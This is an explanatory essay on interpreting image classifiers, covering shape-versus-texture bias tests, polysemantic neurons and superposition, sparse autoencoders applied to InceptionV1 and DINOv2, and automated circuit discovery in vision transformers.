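Geirhos and colleagues used images in which shape and texture point to different answers. They took 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 categories. Style transfer, a method that repaints one picture in the style of another, combined them into 1,280 images. The team used only source pictures that all four of the tested networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 categories, with no hint that shape or texture mattered more. The score ignores answers that match neither cue. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape share is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$:

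| | Choices by shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The preference for texture comes partly from the training images, not only from the networks' architecture. The team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape share rose to 81%. BagNet-9, trained on the same repainted images, reached only 10% top-five accuracy on them. Ordinary ImageNet training seems to favour texture because texture is enough to find the right label.

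However, style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, replaced the textured background with white and left the rest of the image unchanged. The shape share of a standard ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, with no change to its weights. Answers that matched the shape also rose as a share of all images, from about 14% to 44%, so the network was not just giving fewer answers that matched the texture. When the object was also shrunk to half its size, the shape share reached 87.7%.

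The white background makes the object's outline much clearer, so the masked images may be biased towards shape. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded the background and found that shape bias rose steadily in every model. However, their supervised ResNet-50 favoured shape only slightly, and only once the background texture was completely gone. Because the score depends so much on the background, it is a poor measure of a fixed procedure inside the network.

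### Removing one cue at a time

A network may prefer texture when it conflicts with shape and still depend on shape in normal photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names because the silhouette icons in the earlier experiment might have biased people towards shape.

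| Accuracy kept, relative to the original images | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin, a later transformer | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

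Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 depends on local shape, not on texture. The evidence against texture is weaker than it appears from the 80% figure. They found that the filter left about half of the fine variation in place, and they acknowledge that it reduces texture without removing it. They also picked most of the test images because a ResNet-50 was very confident about them. Such images probably contain several clues that are each enough for the right answer. If so, removing one has little effect even if the network normally uses it.

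The results are compatible with the patch-adding account, which concerns how far apart the combined clues are and allows for any kind of clue. A 33-pixel patch can show an eye, a beak or a wheel hub, so a BagNet can use local shape too. In the fine 6 by 6 shuffle, the tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so only about one in forty possible 33-pixel patches lies entirely within one tile. In the coarse 3 by 3 shuffle, more than two in five do. A network that only added up such patches would therefore probably do reasonably well on the coarse shuffle and badly on the fine one, as the basic ResNet-50 did.

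In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the shape share itself, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that when ImageNet networks could choose from all 1,000 labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the original cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Their replacement test uses separate images for the two cues, with ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as brain coral. The network scores $1/r$ on each image, where $r$ is the rank of the correct label, so a correct second guess counts half. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original images and 0.49 on the new ones.

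The new test shows that ResNet-50 can recognise an hourglass by its shape about as well as it recognises brain coral by its texture. It does not show which of the two determines the network's answer when both are available, as they are for a dog, so it is not a clean refutation.

### Same pieces, different object

Doshi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether networks use the arrangement of an image's pieces. They generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model passes a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get one pair in 81 right on average.

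| Model | Pairs with both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 77.8% |

The BagNets' low scores matter because rearranging the pieces creates new edges where they meet, which a patch-adding network could in principle have used. The two ViT-B/16 models have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76% and 75%), but one solves more than three times as many pairs as the other, so accuracy is a poor guide to this score. Training on repainted images greatly raises the shape share but hardly affected this score. It probably taught ResNet-50 to ignore texture without teaching it to use the whole arrangement. The test is small, with 72 pairs of computer-generated paintings that are unlike ordinary photographs, but differences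 of this size are unlikely to be noise.

Doshi's team also intervened inside DINOv2. When they let each patch exchange information only with patches up to two steps away, the score fell sharply, most of all in the middle layers. When they blocked only the nearby patches, it barely changed. This is causal evidence that the model combines distant parts of the image, which comparing errors could not provide. It doesn't identify which parts the model combines or by what rule. Han, Kim and Kwak (*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, 2025) identified such parts in one small case. They found that a CLIP feature for a roaring face depends on eyes and a nose together, and that an open mouth is not enough.

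Vision-language models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, choose shape over texture on the cue-conflict images more often than ordinary classifiers but less often than people. Gavrikov and colleagues measured shape shares of 53 to 74% when the models answered multiple-choice questions. Rewording the prompt moved one model between 49% and 72%, so its encoder must pass on both cues. In the models they could inspect, the language model then put nearly all its confidence in one cue. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to current systems. Training with language also seems to affect which cue small encoders favour. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard encoders still favour texture on a small cue-conflict dataset and that guidance from language shifts them towards shape.

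### Could both accounts be true?

InceptionV1 could use both parts and local texture to recognise objects. Like a BagNet, it averages its features over all positions before it scores the labels, so the arrangement of parts can affect the answer only through neurons that have already combined several parts, such as the dog-head neurons. The dispute is about how much those neurons contribute to the final score compared with neurons for fur, eyes and other local clues.

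Suppose $h$ is 1 if the head circuit fires, $t$ is 1 if there is dog fur, and the score for "dog" is $2h + 5t$. Let the best competing label score 4. An ordinary dog scores 7 and wins. Without the head circuit it still scores 5 and wins, but without the fur evidence it scores 2 and loses, as does a dog with elephant skin. If the score were $5h + 2t$ instead, the circuit diagram and the accuracy on ordinary dogs would be the same, but an ordinary dog would lose without the head circuit, and a dog with elephant skin would win.

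Telling these cases apart requires an ablation. A researcher would silence InceptionV1's head neurons, then a similar number of fur neurons, then both groups together in case either is enough by itself. Setting the neurons to their average activation would be preferable to setting them to zero. The researcher would then measure how far "dog" leads the next label, both on ordinary photographs and on cue-conflict images that combine a dog's shape with another object's texture. In 31.2% of InceptionV1's cue-conflict answers, the label matched the shape, so some part of the network must represent shape. If silencing the head neurons removed those answers but didn't affect recognition of ordinary dogs, the circuit would be real but mostly unused on ordinary photographs.

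Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Silencing the curve neurons lowered accuracy, but that could happen whether networks recognise objects by their parts or by local texture, since even a small patch can contain a curve.

*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023) suggests another way both could be true. Li's team generated textures by matching VGG-16's activations to those for a source image. When they left out the strongest activations, much of the structure disappeared, leaving mostly texture. If InceptionV1 works similarly, researchers who study the images that activate a neuron most strongly will tend to find parts, while the far more numerous weak activations carry texture to the next layer. The team did not test which activations decide the label. Networks that keep only their strongest activations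 have a higher shape share, but in Doshi's tests they were no better at telling the wolf from the elephant.

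## Why do many neurons respond to unrelated things, and can the mixture be separated?

Neuron 4e:55, in one of the later layers of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found no shared property in its feature visualizations, such as a pair of round, bright spots that could be either eyes or headlights. The images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. They call a neuron like this polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. It differs from a neuron that responds to dog heads facing left or right, because no single phrase like "dog head" describes everything that activates 4e:55.

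Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections. Suppose that 4e:55 has a weight of 0.3 to a later neuron that responds to cats, trucks and sofas. Three of the nine pairings make sense, because cat faces and cat legs are evidence of a cat, and a car-like front is evidence of a truck. The other six, such as car fronts with sofas, are probably side effects that other weights have to cancel. We can't tell from the 0.3 which pairings matter, and Olah's layer-by-layer test depends on knowing that. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) still describes "interference weights" as a central problem for explaining a network in general and not just its behaviour on one example.

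In at least one case, the network mixes cars with animals even though it can tell them apart. The car neuron in layer 4c detects cars cleanly, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah's team thinks the mixing saves neurons for more important tasks, and that it works as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

An invented example shows how later layers could still tell dogs and cars apart. Suppose a spaniel excites only neuron A, a poodle only neuron B and a husky only neuron C, each with an activation of 1, and a car excites all three at 0.6. A later neuron can detect cars by adding the three activations and subtracting 1.2. A car gives 0.6, while a single dog gives −0.2, which ReLU turns into zero. Another neuron can detect spaniels by subtracting half of B and half of C from A, which gives 1 for a spaniel and 0 for a car. The same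 method works for the other two breeds, so three neurons can carry four features. The scheme fails when a spaniel and a poodle appear together, because the car neuron then receives 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 and fires.

### Three features in two neurons

Olah's team uses the term "superposition" for this way of storing more features than there are neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies it in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data.

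The simplest case has three features and two neurons. The activations of the two neurons are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and each feature is a direction in that plane. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but three fit if they are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_{\text{dog}} = (0.87,\ 0.5), \qquad d_{\text{car}} = (-0.87,\ 0.5), \qquad d_{\text{lamp}} = (0,\ -1)$$

In this example the neurons can take negative values, and a later layer applies ReLU only when it reads the features. To read a feature, the later layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adds the results. A picture of a dog produces activations of (0.87, 0.5). The dog reading is then 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 1, and the car reading is 0.87 × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5, or −0.5.

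| In the picture | Dog reading | Car reading | Lamp reading | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog and car | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Dog, car and lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, ReLU removes the false readings and the answer is exact. Two features together weaken each other to half strength, and three cancel out. The second neuron has an activation of 0.5 for both a dog and a car, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic.

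Superposition therefore causes little interference only if features rarely occur together. If dogs, cars and lamps each appear in 1% of pictures, independently of one another, about 2% of the pictures with a dog also contain a car or a lamp. If each appears in half of all pictures, 75% do. When features were usually present, a toy network with two dimensions kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. It stored more when they were rarely present, but this caused interference that *Toy Models of Superposition* says requires nonlinear filtering, which ReLU does in the table.

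Real layers have hundreds of neurons, and the room for extra features grows quickly with that number. A space with $n$ dimensions can fit only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions it can fit at almost right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

Toy networks show that superposition can arise in training, but they don't show how much of it InceptionV1 contains. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it remains unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally right or merely useful. Researchers can still act on it, because if the features are directions, some method might find them even where no neuron lines up with them.

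### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the directions

The most popular method is the sparse autoencoder, which Thasarathan and colleagues used in a shared form to compare three vision transformers. Let $x$ be the list of activations of one layer at one position in an image. The encoder turns it into a longer list of feature strengths, most of which should be zero:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; W x + c)$$

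The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$, the constants $c$ and $b$ and the dictionary of directions $d_i$ to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the right term penalizes many or strong features. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to set the weight of the second penalty.

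In the example with two neurons, a dictionary with the dog direction can rebuild a picture of a dog with one feature of strength 1. A dictionary with one direction for each neuron needs two features, with strengths of 0.87 and 0.5, which add up to 1.37. The sparsity term therefore favours the dog direction. This only works if a feature's strength can't be made small by lengthening its direction. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses directions of length 1, which prevents this, while Gorton lets the lengths vary but scales the strengths by them.

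The sparsity term can also favour the wrong features. Rebuilding a dog and a car together from two separate features of strength 1 adds a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single "dog with car" feature would add only $\lambda$. If dogs often appeared with cars, the autoencoder might learn this combined feature even though the network never uses it. Sharkey's team mentions such compositions among the reasons to doubt that the sparsest description is the easiest to understand.

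Researchers inspect features much as they inspect neurons, using example images and feature visualizations. Gorton divided the range from zero to each feature's highest activation into ten equal bands and drew random images from every band. This guards against naming a feature based only on the images that activate it most strongly, a problem that Zimmermann and colleagues found with neurons. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, a user instead starts with a patch of an image, and the autoencoder finds patches from other images that activate the same features.

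### Back to InceptionV1

Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1. The autoencoder for the first layer had twice as many features as the layer had neurons. The next two had four times as many, and those for layers 3a and 3b had eight times as many. She sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph and trained each autoencoder on five billion activations. Most positions show dull background and produce small activations, so she sampled strong activations more often to save computing time.

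The dictionaries separated some neurons that had been hard to explain. Olah's team could not categorise neuron 44 in the second layer, but Gorton's autoencoder divided it into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, for colour contrast and for complex striped patterns. The dictionaries also split a neuron in layer 3b that detects boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, into a general boundary feature and one for fur.

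Her main test was whether the features filled gaps in the orientations covered by the ten curve neurons. She measured the features' responses to drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations that no neuron covered. The layer therefore holds information about these curves that a list of its neurons would miss.

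Gorton also examined neuron 359 in layer 3b, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the highest activation of the feature for both curves fell, while those of the single-curve features grew. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

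She describes the work as a very early report. She gives examples that she thinks are typical, but doesn't try to show this systematically. In layers 3a and 3b she trained only on neurons with one size of window, because she assumed that a feature stays within such a group. She also didn't put the reconstructed activations back into InceptionV1 to see whether it still classified photographs correctly, so we can't tell from her results how much the dictionaries miss.

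The polysemantic neurons that started this discussion are in later layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that earlier work found interpretable features in polysemantic neurons of layer 5b, near the output. It also reports that with the standard method, many features rarely or never activate. In one dictionary of 34 million features, only 12 million were alive. The study therefore uses a variant that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, which removes the need for $\lambda$.

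### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

A sparse autoencoder is trained on activations and doesn't use the weights that produced them. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues start from the weights instead in *PURE* (2024). They assume that each meaning of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit in the layers below, so 4e:55 should receive its input from different neurons when it responds to a cat than when it responds to a car.

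For a neuron $k$, they take the 100 images that activate it most strongly. For each image, they estimate how much every neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed:

$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the lower neuron, and the derivative measures how much a small change in $a_i$ would change $a_k$. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from a whisker neuron, 1 from a car-grille neuron and 0 from a carpet neuron. A cat on a carpet might activate these three neurons at 3, 0 and 5. Their contributions are 3, 0 and 0, because the carpet neuron has no effect on this neuron. A car gives contributions of 0, 3 and 0. K-means, a standard clustering method, then sorts the 100 lists of contributions into two groups, and each group becomes a "virtual" neuron. A new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose average list is closest to the image's own.

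Dreyer's team tested PURE on the layer before the output in three sizes of ResNet. One neuron responded to both lipstick and boars. Another responded to white spots on dark round objects and on bird wings, which are more closely related. To score the split, the team cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops looked. A good split has similar crops within each group and different ones across groups. PURE scored better than an earlier method that clusters the activations themselves, and nearly as well as clustering the crops by appearance with DINOv2. Clustering the activations does worse because they also reflect irrelevant content. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its images were far apart in the activations if one contained a boat and another an aeroplane.

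PURE identifies a cause for each of a neuron's meanings, which an explanation of the network's algorithm needs and a dictionary of directions doesn't provide. But it describes these causes in terms of the neurons one layer down, which may be polysemantic themselves. K-means returns two groups whether or not a neuron has two meanings, so the researcher has to judge from the distance between them whether the split is real. The groups also come only from the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly, so a meaning that activates it more weakly may not get its own virtual neuron. PURE also can't recombine a feature that is spread over many neurons. Applied to the dog neurons that share InceptionV1's car feature, it would at best return a separate car part for each of them, and someone would still have to notice that these parts belong together.

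### Two runs, two dictionaries

Most newer work applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2. If an autoencoder recovers the features that a network uses, then training it again should recover the same ones. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which determines where training starts. They paired the features of the two resulting dictionaries one to one, making the overall match as close as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical dictionaries.

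The table gives their results for DINOv2 with dictionaries of 2,000 features. The middle column shows the share of the activations' variation that the dictionary reproduces.

| Method | Variation reproduced | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Sparse autoencoder that keeps the strongest features | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex matrix factorization, an older method | 55.5% | 0.93 |
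| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Fel and colleagues interpret an agreement of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the features reappear in a second run. But the average would also be 0.54 if every feature's match were 57 degrees away, in which case none would reappear. Either way, a circuit diagram drawn from one of these dictionaries might not be reproducible from another. In one example, the second most important feature for recognising rabbits had no good match in the other run.

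Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires every direction to be a weighted average of activations that real images produce. In practice they average over 32,000 representative activations and allow small deviations. The method reconstructs activations nearly as well as the best standard autoencoders, and its results are much more repeatable. But a method that always returned the same meaningless directions would score a perfect 1 for repeatability, so Fel's team added two tests with known answers.

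One test measures how closely the dictionary's features match the directions that a classifier's last layer uses for its labels. On a ResNet with 32,000 features, the average similarity to the closest feature was 0.31 for the standard autoencoder and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal one. The other test uses collages of four objects from a fixed set and checks whether each object has a feature that signals its presence. On DINOv2, the standard autoencoder reached an accuracy of 81%, barely better than the 80% of principal component analysis, which can't find more directions than there are dimensions. The relaxed archetypal autoencoder reached 94%. These accuracies are less impressive than they look because the sets contained only 9 to 20 objects. If every object is equally likely to appear, a feature that never fired would be right 56 to 80% of the time.

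Researchers also choose the number of features rather than discover it. Thasarathan and colleagues used 6,144 for DINOv2 and two other networks together, while *Archetypal SAE* used 2,000 for DINOv2 alone (see the table above). The number of features active at once depends on the method too. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which combines vision models with autoencoders from language models, reports averages of about 5 for CLIP and 9 for DINOv2.

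### What 32,000 features of DINOv2 reveal

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used the archetypal method to build a dictionary of 32,000 features for the last layer of a DINOv2 model. In that layer, each image patch has a vector of 768 numbers. The dictionary describes each vector with an average of eight active features and reproduces just over 88% of the variation in these vectors.

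Whether the missing 12% matters depends on what it contains, because a small difference in the activations can change the network's answer from one dog breed to another. A direct test is to replace the activations with their reconstruction and measure how much worse the network performs. The figures that Sharkey's team cites come from language models. With a dictionary of 16 million features inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The drop in performance could be smaller or larger for an image network.

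Some features are easy to misname. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features fires everywhere except on the animal. The feature disappeared when Fel and colleagues removed the animal from the picture, so it would be wrong to call it a background detector based only on the highlighted patches. The researchers call these "Elsewhere" features and describe their meaning as "not the object, but the object exists". Attention makes this possible by letting a patch of lawn receive information about a rabbit on the other side of the picture. Understanding such a feature requires changing the image as well as looking at where the feature fires.

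Other findings fit poorly with the idea of a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular directions. Three features fired across the whole dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Some pairs of features, such as white shirts and black shirts, had almost exactly opposite directions. Each pair looks like a single scale that the autoencoder had to split in two because it allows only positive strengths. The directions were also more similar to one another than random directions would be, and clustered in a small part of the space.

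This last finding may partly come from the method. In *Archetypal SAE*, the archetypal dictionaries were also far more clustered than the standard ones. By one measure, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder's dictionary effectively filled about 6 dimensions, compared with 142 for the standard autoencoder that keeps the strongest features, on the same DINOv2 activations. Forcing every direction to be an average of real activations presumably pulls the directions together.

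Fel's team proposes that each patch is a sum of several mixtures, each between a few landmarks. A patch of rabbit might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. This follows naturally from how attention works. Each head outputs a mixture, a weighted average whose weights add up to one, and the model then adds the heads' outputs. In one test, mixtures of only ten landmarks per image reconstructed the patches as well as the autoencoder did. The team says such results are compatible with the proposal but don't prove it, since other mechanisms could produce the same patterns.

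### Features with more than one dimension

A sparse autoencoder has particular trouble with properties that vary continuously. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview from the interpretability company Goodfire, cites evidence that image models represent colours on smooth surfaces, arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. The orientation of a curve is a simpler case because it varies around a full circle.

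Suppose a layer represents orientation as a point on a circle, and a dictionary covers the circle with ten evenly spaced directions, using one at a time. A curve halfway between two directions is 18 degrees from the nearest, which leaves $\sin^2 18°$, or about 9.5%, of its representation's squared length unexplained. With twenty directions, the worst case is 9 degrees and 2.4%. A larger dictionary therefore always looks better by this measure, although the layer still stores only one angle. Sharkey and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a dictionary could devote one feature to every data point, and its perfect reconstruction wouldn't help explain the layer.

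Gorton's additional curve features show that layer 3b distinguishes orientations that no single neuron covers. But they may not be separate features that the network lacked the neurons to store, because an autoencoder would also divide a single circle into several features.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* argues that a group of features can reveal such a shape even though no single feature covers all of it. To study how features divide up a shape, the company trained an autoencoder on synthetic data with known shapes, including spheres and Möbius strips. Goodfire's alternative is to look for small groups of directions from the start, like the blocks that *Structuring Sparsity* fitted to InceptionV1. Goodfire reports that most concepts in the vision models it examined have more than one dimension. This is a developer's claim about its own method, but the circle of curve orientations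 is a good example of such a concept.

### Does every unit need a simple meaning?

Olah's team hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) takes the second route, converting CLIP's features into a much longer, mostly inactive list during training rather than afterwards. It reports that these features are about as interpretable as an autoencoder's and that the model remains competitive. The features also still connect images with text, a connection that autoencoders trained only on the image side lose. Sharkey and colleagues are less hopeful about this approach in general, because many earlier attempts made the network worse and still allowed superposition. Making CLIP's output features sparse also does not explain how the earlier layers compute them.

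In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano compares neurons to transistors, which calls into question the goal of separating a neuron's meanings. The same transistor helps run spreadsheets, music and games, but nobody would try to understand a computer by separating the transistor's spreadsheet meaning from its music meaning. He thinks a neuron will often make sense only together with many others, and he suspects that the word "polysemantic" may stop being useful in powerful systems.

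He wrote this in 2021 about neurons, and a defender of sparse autoencoders could reply that neurons were the wrong units. The "Elsewhere" features suggest that the problem may return with the features that sparse autoencoders find. Each can be described in a sentence, but the sentence refers to an object that other features have to detect.

Christiano also admits that the evidence had gone against him. He would have predicted that existing networks were highly polysemantic, so the success with curve detectors made him think that things might stay simple for longer than he expected. I don't think that success should have changed his mind much, because it concerned an early layer and the handwritten circuit recovered only half of the lost accuracy.

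His replacement test doesn't require separating the mixture, because the code could replace a whole group of mixed neurons at once. Separation would still help if it made the code easier to write, but neither reconstruction error nor agreement between runs measures that. Sharkey's team similarly complains that sparse autoencoders decompose the activations a mechanism receives and produces, but not the mechanism itself. Someone with a perfect dictionary for two neighbouring layers would know what every variable stands for, but would still have to work out how the weights turn the first layer's variables into the second's.

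## Can software find the circuits automatically?

Olah's team found the curve, dog-head and car circuits by studying images and weights one neuron at a time. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and tracing a circuit by hand for each one in every new network is impractical. Several groups have therefore written software that searches for the circuit behind a given behaviour.

### Score, remove and test

Most of these programs work the same way. A researcher chooses a task, such as recognising zebras, and collects example inputs. The program scores each component or connection by its effect on the task, removes the ones with little effect and tests whether the rest can still do the task.

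*Towards automated circuit discovery for mechanistic interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits in language models by testing the removal of one connection at a time. For a circuit that compares numbers in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections. People had already found all 68 by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, now combines thirteen such search algorithms with six ways of checking their results.

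The simplest way to remove a connection is to set the activation it carries to zero, but this can exaggerate how much the network depends on the connection, as Christiano warned about neurons. Activation patching avoids this by replacing the activation with the one the network computes for a different input. If that input is the same photograph without the zebra, the patch removes the information the connection carries about the zebra and leaves the rest in place.

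The usual test of the result is faithfulness. Let $M$ be a measure of performance such as accuracy, $E$ the set of all connections and $E_C$ the connections in the circuit. The circuit is faithful if

$$M(E) - M(E_C) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. If the full network recognises 95% of zebras and the tolerance is five points, a circuit that recognises at least 90% is faithful. So is a circuit that recognises 100%, although it must then succeed on photographs where the network fails. The formula limits how much worse the circuit may be, but not how much better.

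### Early searches in convolutional networks

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, looked for the circuit behind a single neuron instead of a whole task. They removed kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one neuron to another in the next layer. Their best method scores every kernel that feeds into the chosen neuron by multiplying an activation by its effect on that neuron, as PURE does. They kept the highest-scoring kernels, ran 2,000 photographs through the pruned network and correlated the neuron's activations with those from the original network.

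Some neurons kept nearly the same pattern of activation with only 0.1% of their kernels, while others changed quickly as kernels were removed. Scores based on weight size did worse than scores based on the weights' effect. This matters for the circuits people traced by hand, because those studies mostly followed the largest weights. Hamblin and his coauthors ask what justifies the choice of connections in the car circuit, and how much of the car neuron's behaviour would remain if only those connections were kept.

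*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding the circuit behind a concept defined by example images. The method scores each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by how strongly the earlier one is active and how much it affects the later one. It then picks a fixed number of neurons per layer and revises the choice until it has the neurons most strongly connected to one another. With 100 photographs of cars and five neurons per layer, the method found all four neurons in Olah's car circuit, along with others that respond to cars.

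Even if the two methods find the same neurons, both could have missed others that matter, so Rajaram's team also removed circuits and measured the effect. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on collages of two objects, with labels such as "tabby-pajama". When they cut the circuit for sports cars and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every label that included a loafer, so it still recognized the loafer but no longer the car. Cutting neurons chosen for their large weights had almost no effect, which is another reason not to rely on large weights to find circuits.

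### Painting out the object

Both of these methods select parts of a convolutional network. A vision transformer also moves information between patches and layers, so a list of its important neurons would leave out the routes. In Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, the circuit consists of connections. Their method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC to images and works on two models: a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. It has five steps:

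1. Draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the final class scores. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output from the residual stream.
2. Take 128 photographs of one class that the model classifies correctly. For each, make a copy in which an inpainting program has replaced the object with plausible background.
3. Run the model on the photographs and on the copies, and record what every node outputs.
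4. Go through the edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the painted copy. If this barely changes the score for the right label, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, undo it.
5. The edges that still carry values from the original photograph form the circuit. Measure how often the model now gives the right label.

During this process, a node $v$ receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \,\big]$$

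Here $r_u(x)$ is the output of an earlier node $u$ for the photograph $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the painted copy. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. This works because the residual stream is a sum, so the method can change one node's contribution without changing the others.

As an invented example, suppose that three heads feed the score for "zebra", which is the sum of their outputs, and that the method cuts an edge if doing so lowers the score by less than 0.5:

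| Head | Output for the photograph | Output for the painted copy | Score after replacement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4 | 1 | 4 | Keep |
| Legs | 1 | 0 | 6 | Keep |
| Grass | 2 | 2 | 7 | Cut |

The full score is 7. The grass is the same in both pictures, so replacing it changes nothing and the "zebra circuit" includes only the stripes and legs. But the grass adds 2 to the score. Without it, "zebra" would score 5 and rank below a competing label that scored 6.

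Żukowska's team chose this design to keep accidental associations with the background out of the circuits. It suits a study of how the model processes the object itself, but the background can be part of the algorithm that produces the model's answers, as with the fingers that helped BagNets recognise a tench. A small circuit found by Vi-CD carries the difference that the object makes, while the rest of the network keeps running on the painted copy.

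A full graph with separate inputs for every head would have more than 11,000 edges in ViT-B. Żukowska and her coauthors reduce this to about 2,000 by having the twelve heads in each layer share one input node. A circuit therefore shows which nodes send information to a layer's attention, but not which heads use that information.

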